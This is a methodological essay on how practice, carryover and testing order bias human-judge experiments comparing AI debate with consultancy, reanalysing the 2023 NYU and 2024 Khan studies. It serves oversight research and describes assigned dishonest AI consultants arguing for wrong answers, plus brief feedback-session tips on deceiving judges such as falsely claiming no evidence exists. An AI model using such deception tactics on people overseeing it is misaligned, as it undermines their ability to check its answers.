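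Judges may also drop out. The New York judges found consultancies with human experts harder than debates. If weaker judges quit after a first block of consultancies, the judges who went on to debate would be a stronger group than those who went on to consultancy. Comparing each remaining judge only with themselves would remove this difference in skill, but it would not help if the first protocol had made those who stayed more suspicious, or if debate helps strong judges more than weak ones.

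The third assumption, which Ho and Min call parallel trends, is that the passage of time changes scores by the same amount under both protocols. Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, so practice may add less to a score that is already high. Suppose debate scores six points higher than consultancy in the first period, there is no carryover, and practice adds four points to consultancy but only one to debate. The gap is then two points when debate comes first and seven when consultancy comes first. Averaging the two orders equally gives a gap of 4.5 points instead of the true first-period gap of six.

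An experimenter who uses only two orders cannot tell this from unequal carryover. Guo and Deng (2015) explain in *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment*, a Microsoft paper on testing changes to websites, that both produce the same pattern in the data. Statistical tests for carryover have the same problem.

Ho and Min also show that the usual regression estimate, which pools both periods, is a weighted average of the estimates from each. In the worked example, the gap between protocols is 6 points in the first period and 10 in the second, when debate scores 90 and consultancy 80. Weighting the periods equally gives the balanced result of 8. Adding the second period therefore makes the estimate more precise but pulls it towards the second period's biased figure.

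One alternative is to assign judges at random again before the second period, so that some repeat their first protocol and others switch. Ho and Min ran simulations in which the first treatment changed a personal characteristic that affected the second score. The balanced design gave biased results unless the analysis correctly accounted for that characteristic, but assigning people at random again gave the right answer with every method of analysis they tried.

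Randomly reassigning judges for the second period makes their second protocol independent of their first. Suppose again that consultancy adds six points to whatever comes next, including another consultancy, and debate adds two. In the second period, half the judges using each protocol have come from consultancy and half from debate. Carryover therefore adds four points on average to both protocols, and the measured gap is the true six. If carryover arises only when judges switch protocols, the second-period gap is eight points, which is still too large but closer to the true gap than the 10 points from the balanced design.

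Researchers can also estimate carryover by having some people repeat a treatment. Guo and Deng propose four groups: one gets the new version of a website twice, one gets the old version twice, and the other two switch in opposite directions. Their model assumes that only the new version leaves carryover. That assumption might suit a comparison between debate and unassisted judging, if judges learn little from guessing on their own. It would not suit a comparison between debate and consultancy, because judges can learn from both.

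The drawback of reassignment is that half the judges never serve as their own comparison. Ho and Min consider it better than simple balancing, but they recommend neither for estimating an average effect when researchers could use separate groups.

### The case for a fixed order

Some researchers deliberately use only one order. In *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), 32 people played a tenant negotiating a lease with GPT-4 as the landlord. Everyone completed four negotiations without help, then four more with a display that estimated which terms the landlord would accept. People got better results with the display, especially when they had many terms to negotiate.

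Parmar and Silpasuwanchai give two reasons for always putting the unassisted negotiations first. They argue that people who have seen the display remember the strategies it revealed, so they can no longer negotiate as if they hadn't seen it. They add that people tend to meet new technology in this order, starting with a basic system and moving on to more advanced features.

Contamination is a reasonable concern, because in the reading experiment by Liu, Christian and colleagues, people who had just lost access to AI scored 13 points lower than those who had worked alone throughout. If that whole difference were carryover, and working alone first had no carryover effect, a balanced experiment would exaggerate the benefit of AI by 6.5 points. Always testing people without AI first would avoid that error but add the full effect of practice to the AI score. On these assumptions, the fixed order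 is more accurate if practice adds less than 6.5 points.

Putting the baseline first gives a smaller error than balancing the order if the practice effect is less than half the carryover that the assisted condition would leave on a later baseline. This assumes that the baseline leaves no carryover. An experimenter who uses only that order cannot check whether the practice effect is that small.

Parmar and Silpasuwanchai checked for some order effects by varying the order in which people negotiated one, three, five or seven terms. They found no significant difference in results between the four sequences, and took this as confirmation that learning and fatigue had not distorted their findings. But everyone negotiated without the display first, so the check cannot show whether practice improved their results with the display. Elsewhere they acknowledge that learning or fatigue could have affected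 the later condition. They also kept the six pilot participants out of the main experiment to prevent learning effects, but everyone in the main experiment still had four negotiations' practice before using the display.

The results give some support to their conclusion. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai measured how far each agreement fell short of the best available trade-offs between tenant and landlord. With the display, agreements came 12.4 points closer to those trade-offs when there were seven terms, but only 0.09 points closer when there was one. A general improvement from getting used to the chat window would probably have shown up in the one-term negotiations too. However, practice at negotiating several terms at once could produce much the same pattern as a display that helps people do so.

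Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, also tested people without AI first, but took more steps to limit learning. Their 26 participants either judged whether people earned more than $50,000 or guessed their professions from short biographies. They started with five practice cases and saw the correct answers. They then judged 16 cases alone, without feedback, before judging the same 16 with an AI's prediction and an explanation.

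The researchers wanted to know what people thought before they saw the AI's prediction. They worried that asking immediately beforehand would make people less willing to follow the AI, so they separated the two stages. Practice with feedback probably let participants do some of their fastest learning before the comparison began, and using the same cases in both stages removed any difference in difficulty. Participants often didn't recognise the repeated cases, but they still had a second chance to think about each one. No group judged the cases twice without the AI, so we cannot tell how much that second chance helped. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is more reliable because the researchers randomised which came first.

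A control group that repeats the baseline would solve much of this problem. Suppose judges score 60% without assistance in the first period and 84% with debate in the second. If a randomly chosen control group works unassisted in both periods and goes from 60% to 64%, we can attribute four points of the gain to practice and the other 20 to debate. This design also avoids the risk of contamination from having judges work unassisted after seeing a debate.

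The estimate then applies to judges who have already tried the task alone, and the effect on new judges may differ. Ho and Min discuss a survey experiment on foreign aid in which earlier exposure to the question seems to have mattered. The researchers randomly chose which respondents to tell how little the government spends on aid. Some respondents gave their opinion only after this step, while others answered the same question both before and after it. The estimated effect of the information differed substantially between the two designs, and Ho and Min suspect that answering the question once influenced the second answer.

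Always testing the basic system first, on the grounds that people naturally start there, changes what the experiment measures. An organisation that plans to give debates to staff who already judge answers alone may want to know how much better they will do after the change, including any benefit from experience. A fixed order can be used to estimate that total improvement, but not how much of it comes from debate.

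Neither argument for a fixed order applies well to debate and consultancy. Both protocols teach judges something about how experts argue, so neither is a baseline that the experimenter needs to protect from the other. Overseers also have no established practice of starting with one and later moving to the other.

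## Can a break between protocols undo what a judge has learned?

Reversing the order for half the judges still leaves half of any unequal carryover in the result, so researchers may try to remove the carryover itself by waiting before they start the second protocol. Medical researchers call this break a washout. It works best in drug trials, where researchers know roughly how long to wait.

### Washout in drug trials

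When a company makes a new version of an existing drug, researchers often give each volunteer both versions at different times and compare how much of the drug reaches the blood. The International Council for Harmonisation's guideline *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024) recommends a break of at least five elimination half-lives between the two. An elimination half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of the drug still in it, so after five, 1/32 of the drug remains, or about 3%. That takes 30 hours for a drug with a half-life of six hours and 50 days for one with a half-life of ten days. When the wait becomes impractical, the guideline allows researchers to use separate groups instead.

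Researchers can also check whether the washout has worked by measuring the drug in each volunteer's blood just before the second dose. If the level is above 5% of the volunteer's peak in the second period, ICH advises leaving that period out of the main analysis. Leftover drug is harder to detect when the body also produces the substance, as it does with hormones.

Judges present a similar difficulty, because one who questions a consultant closely after a month's break may have kept the habit from earlier debates or may always have been careful. Researchers also don't know how quickly such habits fade. If the half-life were 30 days, a week's break would leave 85% of the carryover, and reaching the drug-trial standard would take five months. In the worked example, a week's break would reduce the balanced design's error only from 2 points to 1.7.

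### What has to fade in a judge

Of the carryover effects, fatigue probably fades fastest. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, re-analysed six radiology studies to see how doctors' performance changed within a session. *Memory Effects and Experimental Design*, a handbook chapter by Haygood and Evans (2018), reports that in sessions of 60 or 100 cases, the doctors either missed more abnormalities or raised fewer false alarms later on. Sessions of 27 or 50 cases showed neither change. The doctors may have become more reluctant to report abnormalities for reasons other than tiredness, but shorter sessions and a night's sleep are still sensible precautions.

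Expectations may last longer. A judge who has met several dishonest consultants in a row may still distrust experts a month later, because waiting gives the judge no new evidence about how often they lie.

Learned strategy could last longest. A judge could easily remember for months a trick as simple as asking for the sentence after every quotation. Haygood and Evans point out that people can also benefit from earlier learning without consciously remembering it, as they do when riding a bicycle. Some subtler habits might fade within weeks, but so might useful general practice, such as knowing how to use the interface. Judges would then return from a long break with some of their training intact but slightly out of practice, and some might not return at all.

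Memory of particular questions matters only if judges see the same questions or source texts again. It is also the only kind of carryover for which researchers have tested washouts in any detail.

### Breaks in radiology and pathology

The closest parallel to an oversight experiment is a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same medical images under different conditions, such as with and without software that marks suspicious areas. A radiologist who remembers finding three tumours in an image will look for three the next time, regardless of what the software marks.

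The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends at least four weeks between sessions that use the same cases, "to erase reader memory of the images". In one design it describes, readers use the software on half the cases in the first session and on the other half in the second. The design includes no step to erase skill. Readers work both with and without the software in each session, so anything they learn from it about where to look could help them with the unaided cases that same day.

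Many researchers have used shorter breaks. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed 110 radiology experiments published between 1973 and 2016 and found 68 in which memory could have biased the results. Of these, 46 used a break, with a median length of 14 days. The most common length was seven days, and only 19 of the breaks lasted four weeks or more. Six experiments had no break, and the other 16 did not report whether they had one. Haygood and colleagues recommend a break of seven weeks where possible.

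Breaks vary just as much in pathology. *Technical and Diagnostic Issues in Whole Slide Imaging Published Validation Studies* reviewed 45 studies comparing diagnoses made under a microscope with diagnoses from digital images. Breaks ranged from seven days to two years, and 13 studies reported none. *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists* used a break of more than 14 days, following guidelines from the College of American Pathologists.

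### Do readers remember cases?

Evans, Marom and colleagues (2016), in *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?*, asked 11 radiologists to memorise 72 X-rays of various bones and joints, showing each for three seconds. The radiologists then looked at 72 X-rays, half of them repeats, and said which they had seen before. They were right 72% of the time. When they did the same with other X-rays after a delay of 27 to 68 days, they were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

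Other experiments suggest that some memory lasts for weeks. In *Visual Memory Effects on Intraoperator Study Design* (2015), three pathologists recognised 40% of the slides they had seen two weeks earlier and 31% of those they had seen four weeks earlier, though some of these may have been lucky guesses. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), 33 radiologists viewed new chest X-rays of patients they had seen a median of 35 hours before, mixed with X-rays of other patients. They said they remembered 50.0% of the repeat patients, but also 20.2% of the patients they had never seen.

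Readers may also be influenced by a case they don't recognise. Haygood and Evans describe an experiment by Maria Kallergi in which two readers repeated a set of scans within two days, with additional images, and insisted they had not remembered the first reading. Their first two readings were similar, but both differed significantly from a third reading a month later. With only two readers this is weak evidence, but it suggests that asking judges whether they remember a question is not a sufficient check.

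A much longer break seems to work. In *Do physicians remember cases?*, Brunyé, Konold and colleagues had 48 trainee pathologists review five new cases and five they had seen 9 to 39 months earlier. Speed, confidence and perceived difficulty did not differ significantly between the new and repeated cases.

None of these experiments shows that a break removes learned skill. Evans and colleagues tested only whether an image looked familiar. Brunyé and colleagues compared old and new cases in the same session, which could not detect a general improvement in diagnosis because it would have helped equally with both. A judge who forgets every question from a month of debates could still remember how debaters mislead.

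*Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* comes closer to measuring skill. Thirty-nine radiologists rated the same 160 images twice, about seven weeks apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their average score for telling cancer from normal images was 0.73 the first time and 0.72 the second. They may have learned nothing in the first round, or learned something and forgotten it. Trained radiologists also have less to learn from another set of mammograms than new judges have from their first set of debates.

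### Fresh questions and source texts

Researchers can prevent judges from remembering cases by using new questions and source texts under each protocol, as the New York University study did. This is safer than reusing stories after a four-week break. Images in a radiology study often look alike, and Haygood and Evans think three or four weeks is probably long enough to forget them. But Haygood, a radiologist, recalls recognising one X-ray after four years because the tumour had enlarged a blood vessel's channel through the bone. A story with a memorable ending is more like that X-ray than a routine image, and judges spend far more than three seconds on it.

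Radiologists reuse cases partly because suitable ones are scarce, and partly because having every reader see every case gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. Oversight researchers who use fresh questions lose some of that power and have to rotate the questions, but they don't need a long break for judges to forget earlier ones. Their results then apply to judges who are new to the material. Someone who checks an AI system's work on the same software project every day would know the project well and might gain less from a debate about it.

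The FDA also describes a way to reuse a case without a break. The reader gives an unaided answer, then immediately sees the software's marks and can revise it. In an oversight experiment, a judge could guess before reading the debate and revise the guess afterward. This would measure how much the debate changes the judge's mind, but judges might put little effort into a guess they expect to revise. To address this problem, the FDA suggests choosing some cases at random for an unaided reading only, and revealing which ones only after the reader has answered.

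Fresh material does nothing about strategy, because a judge can ask for the next sentence of any story.

### Training judges until their scores level off

Researchers can reduce the effect of practice by training every judge on every protocol until their scores stop rising. In the reader study reported in *Temporal subtraction CT with nonrigid image registration improves detection of bone metastases*, the researchers trained readers on ten extra patients to control practice effects, and separately used two orders and a break of more than 30 days to reduce memory bias.

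Training judges on both protocols before scoring begins also reduces differential carryover, because they have already learned what they can from each. The carryover remains, but it is now part of every judge's skill. The study therefore measures how well the protocols work for people experienced in both rather than for newcomers.

The gap between protocols can differ considerably between newcomers and trained judges. In the worked example, it is six points for newcomers. If training gave judges the same benefits as the first period did in that example, the gap would be 10 points in either order. The 10-point figure would be right for an organisation with a permanent staff of trained judges, but it would mislead one that plans to recruit new people for each task.

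It is also hard to tell when scores have levelled off. If a judge with a true accuracy of 80% answers 20 questions, the score has a standard error of about nine points. Pooling 20 judges reduces this to two points, but the change from one block of questions to the next still has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a real improvement of four points could easily look like a plateau. Scores might also level off in debate long before they do in consultancy, so researchers should check each protocol separately.

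A cheaper option is to have judges practise each protocol just before its scored questions. Similarly, when patients take repeated doses, drug researchers may start the second drug before the first has completely gone, as long as patients take the second for long enough to clear the first and reach a steady level. For judges, practice should help replace habits that fail under the new protocol, such as trusting an unchallenged claim from a consultant. It won't remove habits that still work, such as asking a good question, because judges have no reason to forget them. This differs from the drug case, where the body clears the old drug even if it was useful.

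### Reminders at each switch

Before a block of consultancies, researchers can remind judges that the expert has no opponent and argues for the wrong answer about half the time. This should prevent confusion about the rules and may correct expectations that judges formed from a chance run of cases. For instance, a judge who has just seen six of eight consultants lie might otherwise expect most of the next ones to lie too.

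A learned strategy, like the deep breathing in Athabasca University's example, will probably persist despite a reminder. Kallergi's readers didn't believe their first reading had affected their second, so telling them to ignore the first reading would probably not have helped.

A reminder can also become part of the protocol. Judges who have just read that a consultant may be lying will probably question the consultant more closely than judges who read the rules a week ago. If only judges who switch protocols see the reminder, it adds a difference between the first and second periods. All judges should therefore see it at the start of every block, including the first. The experiment then measures consultancy with a warning, which may work better than consultancy in an organisation that gives none.

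### Returning to the first protocol

Researchers can also repeat the first protocol at the end to measure how much judges have changed. The table extends the worked example to three periods, on the assumptions that practice adds four points each time, that carryover comes only from the immediately preceding protocol, and that repeating a protocol adds nothing beyond practice.

| Order | First score | Second score | Third score |
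|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, consultancy, debate | 80 | 80 | 94 |
| Consultancy, debate, consultancy | 74 | 90 | 84 |
| Debate throughout | 80 | 84 | 88 |

Judges who return to debate after consultancy score 14 points higher than they did at the start. Separating the effects of practice and consultancy requires a comparison group that does only debates. That group reaches 88% in the third period, so practice accounts for eight of the 14 points and the consultancies in between account for the other six.

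Including the third period in the main comparison can make the bias worse. Judges who start and end with debate average 87% with it and score 80% with consultancy, a gap of seven points. For judges who start and end with consultancy, the gap is 11 points. The average of the two orders is nine points, while the first two periods alone give eight and the true gap is six. The estimate gets worse because all the added scores come from judges who have already tried both protocols. It is better to base the main comparison on the first two periods and use the third only as a check.

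Judges could change and still get the same score, because fatigue might cancel out the benefit of practice. Small changes are also hard to detect. With 20 judges and 20 questions per block, the difference between two blocks has a standard error of nearly three points, the same as in training.

The same check can test a washout directly. Researchers could randomly assign judges a break of either a day or a month before the final debates. If both groups still scored about 94%, the longer break would have had little effect. If the group with the month's break fell back towards 80%, the break would have removed much of what those judges had learned, including the benefits of general practice, which researchers might have preferred them to keep.

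## Did earlier practice with debate affect the 2023 New York University result?

Michael and colleagues did not balance the order of debate and consultancy. They collected human debates for about four months before they developed consultancy, so many judges already had a lot of debate experience when they started consultancy.

The timing matters because later researchers have built on this comparison. Earlier experiments with one or two rounds of debate had found no significant gain in accuracy, though their judges could also skim the story for 90 seconds. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) describes the New York study as the first to measure debate against consultancy. Carro and colleagues name four later studies that used the same baseline.

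### The experiment and its timeline

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but that everyone got right with unlimited time. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters. Judges could rarely guess the answer before the experts began. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

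Michael and colleagues ran pilots in the autumn of 2022 and collected data from February to August 2023. They developed consultancy in June and added GPT-4 as an expert in July.

| Protocol | Earliest start | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | February | 154 | 84% |
| Human consultancy | June | 96 | 74% |
| AI debate | July | 87 | 78% |
| AI consultancy | July | 76 | 80% |

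The difference between the two human protocols has a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about zero to 20 points, so chance could account for much of the difference.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully control data collection, citing limits on engineering time, participants' availability and their own foresight. The group of participants also changed over the spring and summer, and some people worked much faster than others.

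The New York University researchers wanted their judges to gain experience. They revealed the correct answers, hoping to get as close as they could to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. But judges had four more months to approach that state in debate than in consultancy.

The number of sessions gives a rough idea of how much practice people got. If the 19 participants, who served as both judges and experts, had split the sessions equally, each would have judged about eight human debates and argued in 16, and judged about five human consultancies and been the consultant in another five. The true totals may be higher, because there were also pilots and the published results cover only the harder questions.

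### What the feedback sessions taught

Participants also learned from each other. Michael and colleagues held regular feedback sessions to discuss debates and consultancies that had gone wrong, using only stories that everyone had finished with. By the time these sessions became regular, participants were already quite experienced with human debates but were still learning to handle consultancies and AI experts, so most of the discussion was about those.

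The advice for judging a consultancy included:

- Push for plenty of evidence, and ask the consultant to extend quotations.
- Ask for passages by line number, including random ones from parts of the story that the consultant has not covered.
- Describe how the other answer could be true. The consultant will look harder for evidence against it, and may reveal a lie in the process.
- Ask for evidence against the other answer, because this makes it harder for the consultant to reply that the story doesn't mention it.
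- Ask for long quotations from the beginning and end of the story.

Judges learned to ask GPT-4 for a summary of the whole story, because it might reveal the right answer even when it was arguing for the wrong one.

Two published transcripts show judges using tactics like these. In one, the judge had to identify the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person whose body doctors have adapted to life on another planet. The consultant argued for the wrong answer, that changelings gain superhuman powers. The judge noticed gaps between the quoted passages and kept asking for the missing text. The consultant eventually supplied the words "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling", and the judge reached the right answer after nine rounds.

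In the other transcript, the judge asked for the first and last 500 characters of a story about rival spies, but still chose the wrong answer after 11 rounds. Another judge, who saw a human debate on the same question, answered correctly after three rounds. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts because they were interesting, so we cannot tell from them how often the tactics worked.

In *I Told You So!*, a paper on lie detection, people who knew more about the signs of lying were slightly better at recognising true statements but no better at recognising lies. The paper suggests that strategic questioning may help more because it draws out details that people can check.

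### Did practice help debate or consultancy more?

Some of what judges learned would have helped them under either protocol. This would have raised consultancy scores more than the average debate score, because the debates included the judges' first attempts. Debate's true lead would then be larger than ten points. The feedback sessions may have added to this effect, since they focused on consultancy.

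Other skills may have been useful only in debates. Judges had more time to develop these skills than to learn how to question a consultant, so the study may have compared experienced debate judges with relative beginners at consultancy. If so, the extra practice would partly explain debate's lead.

The published totals are consistent with either explanation. Suppose half the debates took place before June and half after, and accuracy rose from 80% in the first half to 88% in the second. The average would be the published 84%. All the consultancies took place in the second half, and their accuracy was 74%.

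If the eight-point rise came from general skill, we should compare the two protocols over the same months, when debate leads by 14 points (88% to 74%). If it came from skill useful only in debates, judges were as new to consultancy in June as they had been to debate in February. We should then compare consultancy with the early debates, which gives debate a lead of six points (80% to 74%).

Practice specific to debate probably does not explain the whole lead. If it did, beginners would have scored only 74% in debates too. With half the debates at that level, the other half would have needed 94% accuracy to bring the average to 84%. Michael and colleagues estimate that accuracy could not exceed about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

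Judges might have mastered debate faster, in two or three sessions, in which case beginners judged fewer than half the debates. But judges could probably have learned consultancy almost as quickly, and then beginners would have judged fewer than half the consultancies too.

Habits that judges formed in debate could also have lowered their consultancy scores, for example by making them too ready to believe a claim that nobody disputed. Because debate came first, any such harm would add to debate's measured lead. But to produce the whole lead, the harm would have to exceed the benefit of general practice by ten points. That seems unlikely, because judges saw the correct answer after every session and discussed their mistakes.

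AI debate and AI consultancy both started in July, so comparing them gives a rough check. If judges had developed a strong skill specific to debates, it should have helped them in AI debates too, but they were right 78% of the time in AI debates and 80% in AI consultancies. This is weak evidence because the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points either way, and because the AI debaters were poor at responding to each other's arguments, which gave judges less chance to use what they had learned.

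Practice may also have affected how long the sessions took. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies, which Michael and colleagues count as an advantage of debate. But participants had advised each other to ask consultants for more quotations, and each request takes another round. This advice may also help explain why consultants quoted more per round than debaters.

### The experts were learning too

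On average, each participant argued for the wrong answer in about eight debates and two or three consultancies. The feedback sessions also included advice on deceiving judges. If a judge asked for evidence for the other answer, a dishonest consultant could say that the story contained none. The consultant could also appear cooperative, especially if the judge was becoming suspicious.

People usually respond more slowly and make more errors when they lie than when they tell the truth. In *Learning to Lie*, Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012) cite earlier research in which training made lying easier. Misleading a judge over several rounds is more complicated, but participants probably got better at it with practice too.

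Experts who are better at lying should reduce judges' accuracy more in consultancy than in debate, because a consultant has no opponent to expose the lies. All the consultancies took place after the experts had time to practise in debates, so debate's lead may be larger than it would have been if both protocols had started in February. The comparison with practised experts may be more useful for research on AI oversight, because researchers want to know whether a protocol will still work when AI systems become good at deception.

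But habits from debate could also make someone a worse consultant. In the changeling consultancy, the consultant opened by mentioning that one character wanted a shorter prison sentence and said "debater B" would surely bring this up. The judge replied that there was no debater B. Addressing a point the opponent is likely to raise can make sense in a debate, but with no opponent, the consultant had simply volunteered evidence for the correct answer. If this happened often, it would have raised consultancy scores and reduced debate's lead.

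Judges may also have gradually learned how particular experts tended to lie, which would have helped them most in later sessions. The group was small, and although the experimenters hid participants' identities during each session, people could see who had taken part once they had filled in a feedback form.

### What the robustness check can show

The participants changed over time, so the judges who did the debates may have differed in skill from those who did the consultancies. For example, if several of the best judges had left in May, debate would look better only because better judges had used it.

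To check this, Michael and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, which combines effects that are the same for everyone with effects that vary between people. In words, it is:

log-odds of a correct verdict = overall level + protocol effect + judge's general skill + judge's extra skill with that protocol

The statistical model's estimates imply that a typical judge would be right about 86% of the time in human debates and 75% in human consultancies. The difference remained significant (p = 0.0487), so changes in the mix of judges do not seem to explain debate's lead.

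The New York University researchers also checked whether the choice of story mattered. Verdicts about the same story varied about as much as verdicts overall, so there is no clear sign that the debates used easier stories. This check is rough because there were fewer than three debates per story on average.

Neither check accounts for judges' growing experience. The model includes who the judge was, but not the date or how many sessions the judge had already completed. If a judge's accuracy rose from 80% in the first half of their debates to 88% in the second, the model would give the same estimates as if it had been 84% throughout. The term for skill with a particular protocol is also constant over time, so it doesn't capture improvement either.

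Baayen, Vasishth and colleagues (2015), in *The Cave of Shadows*, discuss this problem in experiments on language and memory. A model can account for differences in speed between participants without accounting for how each person changes during the experiment. In one example, a participant became faster over 800 trials, with many ups and downs. They recommend adding a curve to the model to capture such changes, and show that learning or fatigue can alter the effect researchers want to measure.

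Baayen and colleagues also warn that p-values are less trustworthy when a model leaves out patterns over time. This is a particular concern for a p-value of 0.0487, which even a small correction could move above 0.05. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) have released the study's data, so other researchers can try adding the missing terms.

In the model, judges also differed from one another much more in AI consultancies than in human ones. Some judges may be better at questioning GPT-4, or some may have learned the relevant tricks earlier in the summer, but the model cannot separate these explanations without information about time.

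### How much the result still supports

The study provides moderate evidence that debate helps experienced judges more than consultancy does. The order of the protocols probably did not create all of debate's ten-point lead, because general practice and the feedback sessions should both have helped consultancy. But the true lead could easily be several points larger or smaller, and the small number of sessions adds more uncertainty than the order does.

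The result is less informative about people who are new to both protocols. *alignment workshop 2023* (2023), a set of slides about the study, describes "a fairly intensive many-month effort" with experienced debaters. An organisation that gave debates to untrained staff should not expect the same 84% accuracy, and it might find a different gap between debate and consultancy.

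## What did rotation control in the 2024 study of language-model debaters?

Khan and colleagues controlled the order of testing much more closely than the New York University team. They rotated the questions so that every protocol was tested on the same ones, and mixed the protocols in random order. Practice and question difficulty can therefore explain very little of debate's ten-point lead over consultancy (88% against 78%). Debate's 28-point lead over unassisted judging is less certain, because judges did the unassisted questions later and from a separate batch.

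The judges had the same task as in New York, but the experts were language models. Every session lasted three rounds. Each of the two debaters could write up to 150 words a round, and a consultant could write up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words of argument in either format.

Debate and consultancy each had a static version, in which the judge read a finished transcript and then decided, and an interactive version, in which the judge could question the experts between rounds. Static consultancy still needed someone to question the consultant, so GPT-4-Turbo did this in the judge's place.

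### Training and selection

In the first week, the 30 recruits answered six easy questions about *Slate* magazine articles under each of the four protocols and saw the correct answer after each question. In the second week, they answered six hard questions per protocol about the science-fiction stories, without seeing the answers. Khan and colleagues never showed judges the answers to hard questions because they wanted oversight methods that work on hard problems even when people have learned them on easy ones.

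They also selected judges without using those answers, dropping everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and everyone whose written explanations they had rated as poor. Ranking the judges by agreement gave a very similar order to ranking them by accuracy, so the 21 who stayed were probably more accurate than the average recruit.

### Matching questions to protocols

Khan and colleagues used their Latin square to assign a protocol to each judge for each question, rather than to set the order in which judges used the protocols. The simplest arrangement would divide the main test's 47 questions into four sets of 11 or 12 and the judges into four groups.

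| Judges | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Static debate | Static consultancy | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy |
| Group 2 | Static consultancy | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy | Static debate |
| Group 3 | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy | Static debate | Static consultancy |
| Group 4 | Interactive consultancy | Static debate | Static consultancy | Interactive debate |

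Each judge works under all four protocols but sees each question only once, and every question appears under every protocol. So a hard question lowers the scores of all four protocols by similar amounts, unless it suits one of them better. In the main test, each question received four to eight judgements under each protocol. The models also wrote a new transcript for each judge, so a badly argued debate could mislead only one judge.

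The software then shuffled the questions for each judge, which mixed the protocols together. For any one judge, the average debate might come about four places earlier or later than the average consultancy. Over 21 judges, that difference shrinks to about one place. If accuracy rose by 0.2 points with every question, a one-place difference would change the accuracy gap between protocols by only 0.2 points. Shuffling also spread tiredness over both protocols, which was useful because 12 of the 16 judges who answered a survey found debates easier to judge than consultancies.

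As in New York, judges were never supposed to see two questions about the same story. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, and judges were unlikely to have read them. After applying the limit of one question per story and removing easy and ambiguous questions, Khan and colleagues had 200 left for their experiments with people. The main test and the seven trials before it used 191 questions, but two later experiments bring the total to 247. The later experiments may therefore have reused some stories or included questions that met looser criteria.

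### Drawing each consultant's side at random

The software also chose at random whether each consultant would be honest or dishonest. Khan and colleagues avoided giving every judge equal numbers of each because that could give judges a clue about whether a consultant was honest.

Suppose a judge knows that exactly six of 12 consultants are honest, and is sure that the first five were. Only one of the remaining seven can be honest, so the judge could reject the next one without reading its argument and be right six times out of seven. A judge who only suspected that the numbers were balanced could do the same. With a random draw, the next consultant is honest half the time, whatever came before. Judges may still expect a liar after a run of honest consultants, but acting on that expectation no longer helps them.

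Some judges get more honest consultants than others, which can skew their raw scores. If a judge is right 90% of the time with honest consultants and 60% with dishonest ones, and gets 16 honest and six dishonest, the raw score would be about 82%. An even mix would give 75%. Khan and colleagues corrected for this by calculating accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaging the two. Individual judges remain hard to compare, because six dishonest consultants are too few to measure how well someone resists deception. Across all judges, the numbers of honest and dishonest consultants were close to equal.

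### Experience before the main test

Before the main test, the judges had already taken part in seven trial experiments, in which Khan and colleagues tested different models, prompts and argument lengths.

| Start date | Experiment | Questions | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November to 12 December 2023 | Seven trials | 144 | 2,362 |
| 20 December 2023 | Main test of four protocols | 47 | 953 |
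| 10 January 2024 | Unassisted condition | 24 | 480 |
| 12 January 2024 | Weaker language models as experts | 32 | 519 |

Judges averaged about 112 judgements each in the main test, in addition to 48 in the training and selection weeks. No judge in the main test was using a protocol for the first time, so the data don't allow a useful first-period comparison. The ten-point lead comes from judges with long experience of both debate and consultancy, and may differ for newcomers.

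The judges had somewhat more practice with debate, because each saw 16 debates and no consultancies in the fourth trial. If the other six trials were evenly split, the average judge had seen about 64 debates and 48 consultancies before the main test. This imbalance is small compared with debate's four-month head start in New York, and a judge who has seen 48 consultancies probably has little to learn from another 16.

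Rotation doesn't remove unequal carryover, but there is less opportunity for it in the static version of the test, where judges read finished transcripts. A judge who has learned to ask for the sentence after every quotation can't do so there. Debate beat consultancy in both versions, but the difference was clear in the static version (p = 0.001) and barely significant in the interactive one (p = 0.048).

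Debate's lead over consultancy, estimated from the p-values, was roughly 11 points in the static version and six in the interactive one. Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates, so the smaller interactive lead suggests that they did better in consultancies when they could ask their own questions. The difference between the two leads could easily be chance. If experience did make judges better at questioning consultants, it reduced debate's lead.

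The causes of the judges' mistakes also suggest that practice could have helped judges more in consultancy than in debate. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong verdicts in the main test. In 74% of those from consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A better questioner might have gotten it in the interactive version. In 67% of those from debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, which a more experienced judge could do little to fix.

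### An unassisted baseline after 158 judgements

Each judge had made about 158 judgements since training, in the trials and the main test, before starting Khan and colleagues' unassisted experiment. The main test ran for four weeks, so some judges were probably still working on it on 10 January, but each judge took the experiments in sequence. In the unassisted experiment, the judges saw 24 new questions with two answers each and no transcript, and chose correctly 60% of the time.

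General practice probably did little to distort the comparison with debate. Not counting training, the average judgement in the main test came after about 135 others, and the average unassisted judgement after about 170. A judge who has already made 135 judgements probably learns little from another 35. Any such learning would have raised the unassisted score and made debate's gain look smaller than it was.

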